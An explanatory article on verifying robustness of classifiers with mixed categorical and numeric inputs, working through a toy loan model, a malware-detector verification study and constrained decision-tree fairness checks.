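# Restricting adversarial perturbations to continuous features when verifying models with mixed categorical and numeric inputs

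## What a robustness check claims, and why categories do not fit it

A robustness check tests whether a machine-learning model gives the same answer when its input changes slightly. The idea comes largely from image recognition. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that even very accurate neural networks could classify a picture differently after changes to its pixels too small for a person to notice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as unresolved and gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system fails to recognise a pedestrian.

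Many models in lending, medicine and computer security take a table row that mixes numbers with categories as input. A numeric feature is measured on a scale and may be continuous, like income, or a count, like the number of libraries that a program imports. A categorical feature takes one of a fixed list of values with no distance between them, such as "employed", "self-employed" and "unemployed". A binary feature is a categorical feature with two values. A one per cent rise is meaningful for income but not for employment status, so researchers who check such models often vary only the numeric features and hold every category at its recorded value.

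### Local robustness

A perturbation is a change that a tester makes to an input to see whether the model's answer changes. It can represent an accidental error as well as an attack. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) mentions sensor noise and uncleaned data as ordinary sources of small errors.

To make "slightly" exact, researchers commonly use the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference between two inputs in any single feature. Take a model that reads d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a class y(x). For a maximum change ε (epsilon), the box around x is

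B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i }.

The model is locally robust at x if y(x′) = y(x) for every x′ in the box. All the features may change at once, each by up to ε. This definition suits images well. In one task from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification programs (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), every pixel of a small colour photograph may change by 1/255 of its range. That is one step on the usual 256-level scale, and the photograph still shows the same thing.

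A proof of local robustness covers one box around one recorded input. Researchers therefore repeat the check over a test set and report the certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which they have proved local robustness. This figure may not hold for a second model trained the same way with a different random seed. Le and Cao trained ten networks on images of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Across the ten, the standard deviation was 0.057 percentage points for accuracy and 28.9 points for the share of inputs with a proof at ε = 0.007.

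Sometimes a tester wants only some features to move. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, define a restricted box for this purpose. Let A be the set of features that may change. Then

B(x, ε, A) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for i in A, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every other i }.

They use it to find which pixels of an image keep a decision from changing, but the definition applies equally to a row of a table. If A contains every feature, the result is an all-feature check. If A contains the numeric features but not the categorical or binary ones, it is a numeric-only check.

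### What a verifier returns

Testing points in the box one by one cannot prove robustness, because the box contains infinitely many real-valued points. A verifier is a program that analyzes the box as a whole. In the notation of De Palma and colleagues, it returns 1 if it has proved local robustness, −1 if it has found a counterexample (an input in the box to which the model gives a different class), and 0 if it stops without either result.

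*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and complete if the verifier reports the property whenever it holds. A verifier can be complete without being sound. For example, a program that searches for counterexamples at random and reports "robust" whenever it finds none is complete, because it cannot find a counterexample where none exists. It is not sound, because it may miss one that does exist.

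Sound but incomplete methods are common because exact methods become too slow on large networks. A typical one computes bounds on the model's outputs that are easy to calculate but wider than the true range. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is safe because a property that holds for the wider, relaxed problem must also hold for the original. If the property fails for the relaxed problem, the bounds may just be too loose, and the verifier has to refine them or return "unknown".

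The VNN-COMP scoring reflects the same priorities. A correct answer earns 10 points, giving up earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2026 the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Software that implements a sound method can still have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. Better programming of the verifier would not remove a second limit. Szász and colleagues point out that existing proofs concern a network computed in exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 or 1 depending on the order of the operations.

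All these terms describe the verifier's answer about the box it received. Even a sound and complete verifier will report a counterexample that could never occur in practice if the tester's box contains one.

### Employment status as three numbers

Neural networks compute with numbers, so categories must first be converted to numbers. The usual method is one-hot encoding, which represents a categorical feature with k possible values as k inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. "Employed" becomes (1, 0, 0), "self-employed" (0, 1, 0) and "unemployed" (0, 0, 1). An input is valid if it could describe a real case, so each one-hot group in a valid input has exactly one 1 and 0s elsewhere.

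When a tester draws a box around a categorical input, the box includes values that stand for no category. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between discrete things in the world and the continuous vectors a verifier works on. Their example is a yes/no answer coded as 1.0 or 0.0. A tester can require the input to equal exactly 0 or exactly 1, but each either/or condition drastically increases the computation needed for verification. The most common solution is therefore to let the input take any value from 0 to 1, so the verifier also considers meaningless values such as 0.005 and 0.97.

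*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current standard language for verifier queries. The language has both "or" and equality, so a tester can write down the one-hot rule. The difficulty is the number of cases. One feature with three values gives three cases, but ten features with five values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million combinations, and a verifier may have to work through many of them.

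Edoardo Manino created SAT ReLU, another VNN-COMP benchmark, to catch faulty verifiers. It turns logical formulas with known answers into small neural networks. The inputs stand for true and false, but the verifier receives them as intervals from 0 to 1, which also contain fractions. To exclude these fractions, Manino uses half of each network only to detect non-binary inputs, and adds a condition on a second output that rejects them.

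### One loan applicant

A deliberately simple model shows what follows from all this. Suppose a lender computes

score = 2z + 1.0 × employed + 0.6 × self-employed − 1.0 × unemployed − 1.5

and approves the loan if the score is above 0. Here z is income on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other three inputs are the one-hot encoding of employment status. The applicant has z = 0.44 and is employed, so the score is 0.88 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.38 and the lender approves. The tester clips every input to the range 0 to 1, so "employed" cannot exceed 1 and the two zeros cannot become negative.

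Because the score is a weighted sum, the worst point in any box is where each input has moved as far as it can in the direction that lowers the score. Finding it doesn't require an elaborate verifier.

| Input | z | Employed | Self-employed | Unemployed | Score | Decision | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant as recorded | 0.44 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | approve | yes |
| Worst point, numeric-only, ε = 0.1 | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | approve | yes |
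| Worst point, all-feature, ε = 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.02 | refuse | no |
| Worst point, all-feature, ε = 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | approve | no |
| The applicant, but self-employed | 0.44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.02 | refuse | yes |

With ε = 0.1, the numeric-only check passes and the all-feature check fails. The counterexample is a person encoded as 0.9 employed and 0.1 unemployed. To exclude this input, the check must require that one of the three employment inputs is 1 and the other two are 0. Requiring only that they add up to 1 is not enough, since 0.9 and 0.1 already do.

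In the numeric-only check, the worst score is 0.38 − 2ε, which stays positive as long as ε is below 0.19. In the all-feature check, it is 0.38 − 4ε, because lowering "employed" and raising "unemployed" each subtract another ε, so the check passes only when ε is below 0.095. For any ε from 0.095 up to 0.19, the all-feature check therefore fails for this applicant even though no valid input in the box leads to a refusal.

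With ε = 0.05, both checks pass. But the last row of the table describes a possible person with the same income and a different employment status, and the lender refuses that person. The all-feature check let "employed" fall and "self-employed" rise by only a twentieth of the full change from one status to the other.

### How the two checks relate

As in the example, whenever ε is below 1, the full box around a recorded input x contains the same valid inputs as the restricted box, and the only inputs it adds are impossible ones. If x′ is a valid input in the full box, every encoded category input is 0 or 1 in both x and x′, so the two values differ by either 0 or 1. The box allows a difference of at most ε, which is less than 1, so the difference must be 0 and x′ must have the same categories as x. Conversely, any valid input with the same categories as x and numeric features within ε of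 those in x lies in the full box.

The restricted box lies inside the full box, so an all-feature proof implies the numeric-only one. Boumazouza and colleagues reason the same way about loose bounds, whose place is taken here by impossible people. An all-feature failure, however, may be a false alarm, and the tester can often find out by looking at the counterexample. If its category inputs equal the recorded ones, it is also a counterexample for the numeric-only check. If they contain fractions, the tester has to run the numeric-only check to find out whether the failure is a false alarm.

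The rule also explains why holding categories fixed is attractive in practice. Inside a box with ε below 1, only the recorded category satisfies the condition "exactly one of these inputs is 1", which takes a lot of computation to handle. The tester can therefore fix the category from the start and get the same answer without checking any either/or conditions. However, a numeric-only box around a program that imports three libraries also contains inputs with 3.4 imports, which no program can have, so a numeric-only failure can still be a false alarm even though its categories are valid.

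Neither check covers a change of category, and raising ε does not fix this. Once ε reaches 1, the box fills the whole input space, so it includes every income as well as every category. The check then tests whether the lender approves everyone, including an unemployed person with no income. To let categories change while incomes move only a little, a tester has to treat the two kinds of feature separately. One way is to add constraints that remove impossible inputs, as *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) does for one-hot groups.

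### How a result can mislead

The first danger is that a model fails the check because of its behaviour on impossible inputs. A model learns from rows in which every employment input is 0 or 1, so its behaviour at 0.9 is an unintended by-product of training. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour from a network on inputs it will never receive, and that specifications should exclude them. A lender who rejected the loan model because of the nine-tenths-employed applicant would be rejecting it for an error that no real applicant could trigger.

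Restricting perturbations to numeric features can change the reported figures substantially. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, checked malware detectors and remark that a small change to a binary feature has no meaningful effect on the underlying file. For one of their models, robustness was proved for 19% of files when all features could change and 96% when only numeric features could. They still kept the all-feature check as a baseline, reasoning that its box contains some meaningful files among the meaningless ones. The derivation above shows that, as far as binary features are concerned, the meaningful files are those whose binary features have not changed.

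The opposite danger is that a check appears to guarantee something about categories it never really changed. A report that a model is "robust to perturbations of all features at ε = 0.05" is mathematically stronger than one that covers income alone, but a reader may well take it to mean that employment status has little influence on the decision. That is false for the loan applicant, and it matters if people can misstate their status on the form. With a weighted sum, one could at least extrapolate, since a twentieth of the move from employed to unemployed lowers the score by 0.1 points and the whole move lowers it by 2.0. A neural network's score need not follow a straight line between two categories, so even this estimate is unavailable.

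A numeric-only result is less likely to cause this misunderstanding if the paper states which features it held fixed. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) does so for a related property, global robustness, which concerns pairs of similar inputs anywhere in the input space. Its test on census data allows a limited number of changes in each numeric feature and keeps the categorical features fixed.

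A tester cannot fill the gap by running a numeric-only check and then separately swapping each category with the numbers left alone. Boumazouza and colleagues warn that two features can each be irrelevant on their own and yet decide the outcome together. Consider a second applicant to the same lender, employed and with z = 0.50. Lowering z by 0.1 leaves a score of 0.3, and changing the status to self-employed leaves 0.1, so both tests pass. With both changes at once, the score is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.1, and the lender refuses. To catch this, the tester must repeat the numeric-only check with each alternative category in place, and with many categorical features the number of combinations grows as quickly as before.

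### When the data has been rescaled

The condition "ε below 1" assumes that the codes for two categories lie exactly 1 apart. Often they do not, because many developers standardise their data before training by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a column of zeros and ones where a share p of the rows contains a 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so standardising widens the gap between the two codes from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)). This gap is smallest, at 2, when the values are evenly split, and is about 10 when only one row in a hundred contains a 1. In the malware data of Robinette and colleagues, the binary features ran from 0 to 1 before standardising and from −2.1 to 0.5 afterwards, a gap of 2.6.

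Epsilon must therefore be compared with the rescaled gap. On standardised data, an ε of 1.5 is too small to turn a 0 into a 1, even though it exceeds the original gap of 1 and can move an income by one and a half standard deviations. Changing the category in a one-hot group moves two columns, each with its own gap, so ε must be compared with the larger gap, which is the L-infinity distance. Robinette and colleagues avoid the problem for binary features by setting ε as a percentage of each feature's range. A binary feature's range equals the gap between its codes, so any ε below 100% is too small to reach the other value.

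The gap can be smaller in datasets that give each category a whole number rather than a one-hot group. If a developer numbers ten occupations from 0 to 9 and rescales the column to between 0 and 1, neighbouring codes are only 0.11 apart. A box with ε = 0.15 then contains valid inputs with a different occupation, so the rule that valid inputs keep their categories no longer holds. Which occupations fall inside the box depends on the order the developer happened to choose.

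## A malware detector checked with and without its non-numeric features

In a study presented in April 2024, Robinette and colleagues ran an all-feature check and a more restricted one on the same malware detector networks and the same files. The proof rate was 19% for the all-feature check and 96% for the restricted one. The restricted check changed about one sixtieth as many features, which is a simpler explanation for the gap than the kind of feature changed.

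### The data and the networks

A malware detector reads a program file and classifies it as malicious or benign. An attacker wants to alter a malicious program so that the detector classifies it as benign but the program still works. Robinette and colleagues used BODMAS, a public collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign programs from August 2019 to September 2020. Each program becomes a row of 2,381 numbers, which the researchers sorted by type.

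| Type | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 5 | entropy of the file (how random its bytes look) |
| Counts with a large range | 34 | number of imported libraries |
| Memory-related | 16 | size of the file |
| Binary | 5 | whether the file has a debug section |
| Categorical | 8 | machine type |
| Hashed | 2,091 | hash of the target system type |
| Null | 222 | none given |

Only 13 features are plainly binary or categorical. Hashed values, which a formula computes from text such as a name, make up 88% of the row.

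The researchers standardised every column and trained three small networks. One has no hidden layer, so it computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each of the two classes and picks the class with the larger sum. The other two have a single hidden layer, with 4 and 16 neurons. All three classified about 99% of the test files correctly. Every verification run used the same 100 randomly chosen test files, 43 of them malicious.

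### A small change as a percentage of range

The debug section feature shows why Robinette and colleagues object to small changes in binary features, because no program can have a value of 0.001 in that column. They consider continuous features and counts best suited to small changes.

Setting ε as a percentage of each feature's range lets the same percentage work for features that run from 0 to 1 and those that run from 0 to several billion. In the paper's example, a feature runs from 3 to 567, a range of 564, so an ε of 0.1% allows a change of 0.56 in either direction. If that feature is a count, the recorded value is the only whole number in that interval.

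A percentage of range adapts to each feature's scale, but it does not give equal steps in the standardised values the network receives, because a few extreme files can greatly widen a feature's range. Binary features in the data span at most 2.6 standard deviations, so at ε = 0.1% they can move by at most 0.0026 standard deviations. At least one hashed feature has a value 328 standard deviations below its mean, so its range is at least that wide and it can move by 0.33 or more, over a hundred times as far.

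The researchers ran four versions of the check:

- All 2,381 features move, with ε at 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.1%.
- Counts and continuous features move together, with the same three values.
- Only counts move, with ε at 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%.
- Only continuous features move, with ε at 1%, 5% and 10%.

They chose larger values for the continuous features because they expected those features to tolerate more change. An extra imported library is a real difference between two programs, whereas the average length of the text strings in a file can change slightly without much consequence.

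According to the paper's table of types, the second version perturbs 34 + 5 = 39 features. This is narrower than a full numeric-only check because it also holds the 16 memory-related features fixed, even though one of them, file size, is numeric.

### How NNV and nnenum work

The study used two verifiers. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, runs in MATLAB, and nnenum, from Stony Brook University, runs in Python. Both describe the region of possible inputs as a star set. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define this as the set of points

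x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with linear inequalities that limit the α's.

For a robustness check, c is the recorded file, each v is a direction that changes one feature, and the inequalities limit how far each feature can move. The all-feature check starts with 2,381 of these directions, and the restricted check starts with 39.

The verifier passes this set through the network layer by layer. A weighted sum turns a star set into another star set exactly, so the verifier only has to transform c and the v's. Hidden neurons are harder to handle because each one replaces negative values with zero, which bends the set whenever the neuron's value can be either positive or negative. The verifier must then split the set into pieces or enclose it in a somewhat larger set without the bend.

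In this study NNV worked through up to three steps for each file:

1. It classified 500 random inputs from the box. If the network got any of them wrong, NNV reported a counterexample and stopped.
2. Otherwise it enclosed the possible outputs in a loose set that is quick to compute. If every point in that set gave the right class, it reported a proof.
3. If the loose set was inconclusive, it computed a tighter and slower one. If that failed too, it reported "unknown".

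The random trials take little compute, but they are a weak test when many features move. Suppose the score is a weighted sum in which all 2,381 features matter equally. The worst point moves every feature in the harmful direction. In a random input, most of the changes cancel out, so the typical effect on the score is only about 1% of the worst case. A file can therefore easily pass 500 random trials and still have a counterexample in its box.

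NNV's last step here was still an approximation, whereas nnenum starts from approximations and refines them. Ladner and colleagues describe nnenum as complete for networks of this type, so it can settle some files for which NNV returns "unknown". An "unknown" lowers certified robust accuracy as much as a counterexample does.

### The results

The table gives the percentage of the 100 files for which nnenum proved robustness. The runs are ordered by the number of moving features multiplied by ε, a rough measure of the total movement each run allowed. A value of 1 means the permitted changes add up to one full feature range.

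| Features that move | ε | Features × ε | No hidden layer | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and continuous (39) | 0.01% | 0.004 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Counts and continuous (39) | 0.05% | 0.02 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Counts (34) | 0.1% | 0.03 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Counts and continuous (39) | 0.1% | 0.04 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Continuous (5) | 1% | 0.05 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Counts (34) | 0.5% | 0.17 | 90 | 98 | 99 |
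| All (2,381) | 0.01% | 0.24 | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| Continuous (5) | 5% | 0.25 | 84 | 97 | 96 |
| Counts (34) | 1% | 0.34 | 68 | 90 | 92 |
| Continuous (5) | 10% | 0.50 | 56 | 81 | 82 |
| All (2,381) | 0.05% | 1.19 | 61 | 73 | 71 |
| All (2,381) | 0.1% | 2.38 | 19 | 31 | 34 |

For the network without a hidden layer, NNV matched nnenum in every run, as expected, because this network has no hidden-layer nonlinearity to approximate. For the other two networks, NNV verified fewer files than nnenum in the hardest runs. When all features could change by 0.1%, NNV verified 26% and 27% of files, compared with 31% and 34% for nnenum, so part of NNV's low all-feature score is due to its method rather than the networks.

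The slowest combination, NNV on the largest network with all features varying by 0.1%, took about one second per file on an ordinary computer, so speed was not a reason to restrict the check.

Robinette and colleagues compare the 19% with the 96% at the same ε and conclude that the type of feature affects the verification result. They also conclude that counts are more sensitive than continuous features, because an ε one tenth as large produced a similar fall.

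### Kind of feature or number of features

In all three columns of the table, the share of proofs falls almost steadily as total movement grows, whichever kind of feature is moving. The largest exception is a rise of five percentage points. This pattern raises doubt about whether the kind of feature explains the results.

The network without a hidden layer allows an exact analysis. Call the amount by which the correct class leads at the recorded file its margin. The margin is a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant. Let wᵢ be the weight of feature i in that sum, rᵢ its range, and A the set of features that move. Each moving feature can change by εrᵢ, so the worst point in the box lowers the margin by

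ε × S(A), where S(A) is the sum of |wᵢ| × rᵢ over all features in A.

The verifier proves a file robust exactly when its margin is larger than ε × S(A). Removing any feature from A removes a term that is zero or positive, so the share of proofs cannot fall, whether the tester drops the binary features, the counts or every third column. The same is true for networks with hidden layers, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. The rise from 19% to 96% therefore does not by itself show that the excluded features were the wrong ones to perturb.

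The study lacks a useful control, a run that perturbed 39 of the excluded features and held everything else fixed, but for this network the published figures can nearly substitute for it. All the runs used the same 100 files with the same margins, so a run in which fewer files passed than in another must have had a larger ε × S(A).

With counts moving by 0.5%, 90 files passed, fewer than the 94 that passed with all features moving by 0.01%. So 0.005 × S(counts) is larger than 0.0001 × S(all), and the counts account for more than 2% of S(all). With continuous features moving by 10%, 56 files passed, compared with 61 with all features moving by 0.05%, so the continuous features account for more than 0.5% of S(all). Together, these 39 features are 1.6% of all features but contribute over 2.5% of the worst-case loss. Their contribution is below 6%, based on comparisons where more files passed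 than with all features moving.

So a numeric feature had more influence on this check than the average excluded feature. Moving 39 excluded features of average influence by 0.1% would have lowered the margins by less than moving the 39 numeric ones did, and at least 96 files would have passed. Some choices of 39 excluded features could lower the margins more, since a few hashed columns may have very large weights. But the 77-point gap reflects how many features the researchers held fixed, and it is not evidence that the type of those features made the network look fragile.

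The comparison of counts with continuous features has the same weakness, because there are 34 counts and 5 continuous features. More files passed when counts moved by 1% than when continuous features moved by 10%, but fewer than when continuous features moved by 5%. S(counts) is therefore between 5 and 10 times S(continuous). Per feature, a count has between 0.7 and 1.5 times the influence of a continuous feature, so these figures cannot show which type of feature this network is more sensitive to.

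The argument about binary features could still be right, but it concerns only 5 of the 2,342 excluded features, and those five can move by a combined 0.013 standard deviations at most. They would need extremely large weights to cause much of the fall.

### What the excluded features measure

Whether it was right to exclude the other 2,337 features depends on what they contain. The study's labels, such as "hash of original file", suggest fixed identifiers, but the code for computing such features suggests otherwise. In *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* (2026), Argelich published a set of programs for the BODMAS files that includes the feature extractor from EMBER, another malware dataset. The extractor's groups of features add up to 2,381, the same number as in the study, and it also uses LIEF, the library the study names for reading program files.

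If the features are the same, many of them are sums over names. The extractor hashes the name of each library a program imports to select one of 256 columns, then adds 1 to that column or subtracts 1 from it. Another 1,024 columns record each imported function in the same way. Changing such a column by 0.1% of its range is usually as meaningless as it is for a binary feature, because a program cannot import a fraction of a library.

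Other hashed columns vary almost smoothly. A program file consists of named sections, and 150 columns hold the sizes and entropies of those sections. The hash of a section's name determines which column each value goes to. If an attacker pads a section with 500 bytes, a size column changes by 500. The restricted check was supposed to test small, meaningful changes like this one, but it holds these columns fixed.

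The labels also seem to cover features that involve no hashing. The extractor produces 1,708 hashed columns, but the study counts 2,091 features in that category, so at least 383 of them must be something else. The most likely candidates are the 608 columns that record the share of a file's content made up by each byte value, combination of byte value and entropy, or printable character. These are ordinary fractions, and almost any edit to the file changes some of them.

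The extractor computes a SHA-256 hash of the whole file but doesn't include it in the model's input. If it did, holding the hash fixed would be a mistake, because every change to a file changes its hash.

This affects what can be concluded from the 96% figure. An attacker might append harmless bytes to the end of a malicious program. This changes the file size and the shares of the byte values, but the restricted check holds file size fixed and probably most of those shares as well. An attacker might also import one more library, which raises the count of imported functions and adds new names that change several hashed columns by whole units. The restricted box contains inputs that combine a higher count with the old names, but practically no real program matches them. It does not contain the program that the attacker would actually produce.

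It also strengthens the reason Robinette and colleagues give for keeping the all-feature run as a baseline. The meaningful inputs in that run's box include changes to file size, section sizes and byte shares, and a proof over the box covers them all. A check that moved every truly numeric feature by 0.1% would perturb more features than the restricted run and fewer than the all-feature run. For the network without a hidden layer, its result must therefore be from 19% to 96%, and the study gives no way to narrow that range.

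Both figures also call for caution because each combines results for malicious and benign files. An attacker starts from a malicious file, but more than half of the 100 test files were benign. In principle, all 19 files that passed the all-feature check could be benign, in which case the check would have proved nothing about evasion.

### What later work has done with malware features

The *Malware Detection* tutorial in NNV's documentation is a direct successor to the 2024 study. It uses the same data and the network without a hidden layer, and it sorts the features by whether an attacker could realistically change them. It treats hashed and categorical features as fixed and calls Boolean features "possibly perturbable", but its sample code changes only the counts. The tutorial gives file size as an example of something an attacker can trivially modify, whereas the study classed it as memory-related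 and did not change it in the restricted check.

The tutorial also measures ε differently. Its code adds and subtracts the same number of standard deviations for every feature it perturbs, using values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. In the 2024 study, "0.1%" meant a thousandth of the feature's range. That is about 0.26 standard deviations for the count with the widest range, and far less for a narrow one. Results from one are therefore weak evidence about results from the other, even though the ε values look similar.

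Tumlin and colleagues present malware detection as one of the new application areas of NNV3, the 2026 version of the tool. They cite the 2024 study and describe realistic changes such as appending benign bytes or modifying sections that contain no executable code. They evaluate networks for video, power grids and census data, among others, but report no malware results. The changes they describe go beyond what the published checks cover, because appending bytes alters many of the columns that those checks hold fixed.

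The yearly verification competition has a malware benchmark, MalBeWare, that appears to use images instead. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes it, and it returned in 2026 with three networks and 150 tasks. Ladner and colleagues list these networks as convolutional, a design used mainly for images, with about 4,000 inputs. That fits a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, the format Robinette and colleagues used in the other half of their study, where they turned each byte of a program into a grey pixel and shrank the result. They let every pixel change by up to 3/255, and nnenum proved robustness for 64% to 82% of the pictures, depending on the network.

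Representing a program as a picture makes all its features numeric, but similar pixel values can still have very different meanings. On common desktop processors, the byte 116 can begin an instruction to jump if two values are equal, and 117 one to jump if they differ. Changing a pixel by one grey level, which is invisible in the picture, can therefore reverse the program's logic. In executable code, a byte behaves like a category with 256 values, even though the pixel looks like a number. Shrinking the picture then blends many bytes into one pixel, which makes it hard to tell which programs a slightly altered picture represents.

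Argelich does nearly the opposite of the restricted check and varies only binary features, over the full range from 0 to 1. Each of the detector's 1,000 inputs records whether a specific pair of neighbouring bytes occurs anywhere in the file. The network has 512 hidden neurons and classified 96% of 7,690 test files correctly. To build a verification task, the code selects a set number of pairs that are absent from the file, lets those inputs take any value from 0 to 1, and fixes all the others. This matches what an attacker can do by appending bytes to a program, which can create new pairs but cannot remove existing ones.

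With 50 free pairs there are 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, combinations of additions, and a single proof covers them all. It does not cover pairs outside the chosen 50, which a real attacker could also add. The box also contains fractions, because the condition in Argelich's code that would force every free input to be exactly 0 or 1 is switched off. In a network without a hidden layer this would not change the result, since a weighted sum always has a worst point at a corner of the box, where every free input is 0 or 1. With 512 hidden neurons the worst point may lie between corners, so a counterexample can again be a file that half contains a pair of bytes.

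## Decision trees and packet directions: letting categories change without impossible inputs

To test whether employment status affects a decision, a tester has to let the status change. Letting it range over an interval includes fractional values, like the half-present byte pairs in Argelich's check. The tester can instead give the verifier a list of valid values and allow only those. Francesco Ranzato, Caterina Urban and Marco Zanella do this for decision trees in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*.

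### Two trees and a colour that does not exist

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes/no questions, each comparing one feature with a threshold. The answers lead to a leaf, which holds a label. A forest is a set of trees that vote.

The example in the paper has a single feature, colour, with the values white and black. One-hot encoding turns it into two inputs, so a white person is (1, 0) and a black person (0, 1). There are two trees and two labels, A and B:

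- Tree 1 asks whether the white input is at most 0.5. If so it answers B, otherwise A.
- Tree 2 asks whether the black input is at most 0.5. If so it answers A, otherwise B.

For a white person, the white input is 1, so tree 1 outputs A. The black input is 0, so tree 2 also outputs A. Suppose a tester lets both inputs range from 0 to 1. The resulting box contains (0, 0), which doesn't encode any colour. There tree 1 outputs B and tree 2 outputs A, so the forest returns a tie. A tie differs from A, so the verifier reports that the forest is unstable, meaning that its output changes within the box.

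Ranzato and colleagues attribute this result to the impossible point (0, 0), but the box also contains (0, 1). Both trees output B for a black person, so this forest treats the two colours differently and would remain unstable even without the impossible point. Swapping the two outputs of tree 2 and adding a third tree that always outputs A would produce a real false alarm.

| Input | Person | Original votes | Original result | Altered votes | Altered result |
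|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | white | A, A | A | A, B, A | A |
| (0, 1) | black | B, B | B | B, A, A | A |
| (0, 0) | nobody | B, A | tie | B, B, A | B |
| (1, 1) | nobody | A, B | tie | A, A, A | A |

The altered forest labels everyone A, whatever their colour. A check over the whole box still reports it as unstable, but now only because the box includes inputs with no colour.

### How Silva checks a forest

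The verifier in this work is Silva, an earlier tool by Ranzato and Zanella. For each leaf of a tree, Silva collects the conditions on the path to it and tests whether any input in the region meets all of them. If one does, the leaf is reachable. The tree is robust over that region if every reachable leaf has the same label as the recorded input.

Suppose a leaf requires x₁ ≤ 2, x₁ > −1 and x₂ ≤ −1. Some inputs with x₁ and x₂ both at most 0 reach it, such as (0, −1). No input with x₁ + x₂ = 4 reaches it, because the leaf's conditions keep the sum at 1 or below.

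This test is exact for numeric boxes. Each question concerns one feature, so the conditions for reaching a leaf give one interval per feature, and together these intervals form a box. Two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap in every feature, which a program can check one feature at a time. Silva therefore doesn't need the loose bounds that neural-network verifiers rely on.

A forest takes more work because two leaves in different trees may each be reachable, but never by the same input. Silva therefore stacks the trees, placing a copy of the second tree under every leaf of the first, a copy of the third under every leaf of the second, and so on. Each path through the stack combines the conditions of one leaf from every tree. Ten trees with ten leaves each produce ten billion paths, so Silva searches the most promising ones first for two inputs with different labels. If it reaches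 a time limit, it returns a list that includes every possible label but may also include labels that no allowed input receives.

In the altered forest, one path through the stack requires both colour inputs to be at most 0.5. The point (0, 0) satisfies this and is in the box, so Silva correctly marks the path as reachable. The problem comes from the box, because any box that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) must allow each input to be 0 or 1, and so also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1).

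### Two constraints for each category

Ranzato and colleagues keep the box for numeric features and add two constraints on the k inputs x₁, …, xₖ that encode a category:

- each xᵢ is 0 or 1
- x₁ + … + xₖ = 1

Neither constraint is enough alone. If the inputs only have to be zeros and ones, (0, 0) is still allowed, even though its sum is 0. Requiring only that they sum to 1 still allows fractions, as in the nine-tenths-employed loan applicant, (0.9, 0, 0.1). In a forest, fractions can also cause the same false alarm as before. The point (0.5, 0.5) sums to 1, but neither input exceeds 0.5, so it follows the same path as (0, 0).

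With both constraints, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) remain. Silva would then find the altered forest robust and the original unstable, and the counterexample for the original would be a black person instead of a person with no colour. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* imposes the same requirement on its categories under the name "well-formedness".

Trees are less prone than neural networks to false alarms from slight changes in a category. If every threshold on a category input is 0.5 and ε is below 0.5, a recorded 1 stays above the threshold and a recorded 0 stays below it. Fractional values then don't change the path through the tree, so the all-feature check gives the same answer as the numeric-only one. The loan model's score, by contrast, changed with every tenth of a category. For trees with these thresholds, the constraints matter only if the tester widens the intervals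 enough for the category to change.

### What the constraints let the researchers measure

Ranzato and colleagues used Silva to train trees as well as to check them. Their method keeps a population of 32 trees, recombines and mutates them, and favours those that score well on accuracy and individual fairness. The fairness score is the share of people in the test set who get the same label as every similar person, real or hypothetical.

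They used several definitions of "similar". Under the numeric definition, chosen numeric features may differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations, which is about four years of age in the census data, and everything else stays fixed. Under the category definition, only sensitive categories such as gender or race may differ. A combined definition allows both kinds of difference. The table gives percentages for an ordinary random forest, then for the tree trained for fairness.

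| Data | Accuracy | Numeric | Category | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 82.8 → 80.8 | 85.4 → 95.2 | 91.7 → 100 | 77.5 → 95.2 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 66.6 → 64.1 | 35.5 → 86.0 | 48.0 → 100 | 30.9 → 86.0 |
| Crime (rates by community) | 81.0 → 79.5 | 31.8 → 75.2 | 86.2 → 100 | 32.1 → 75.2 |
| German (credit) | 76.5 → 72.0 | 92.0 → 99.5 | 91.5 → 100 | 90.0 → 99.5 |
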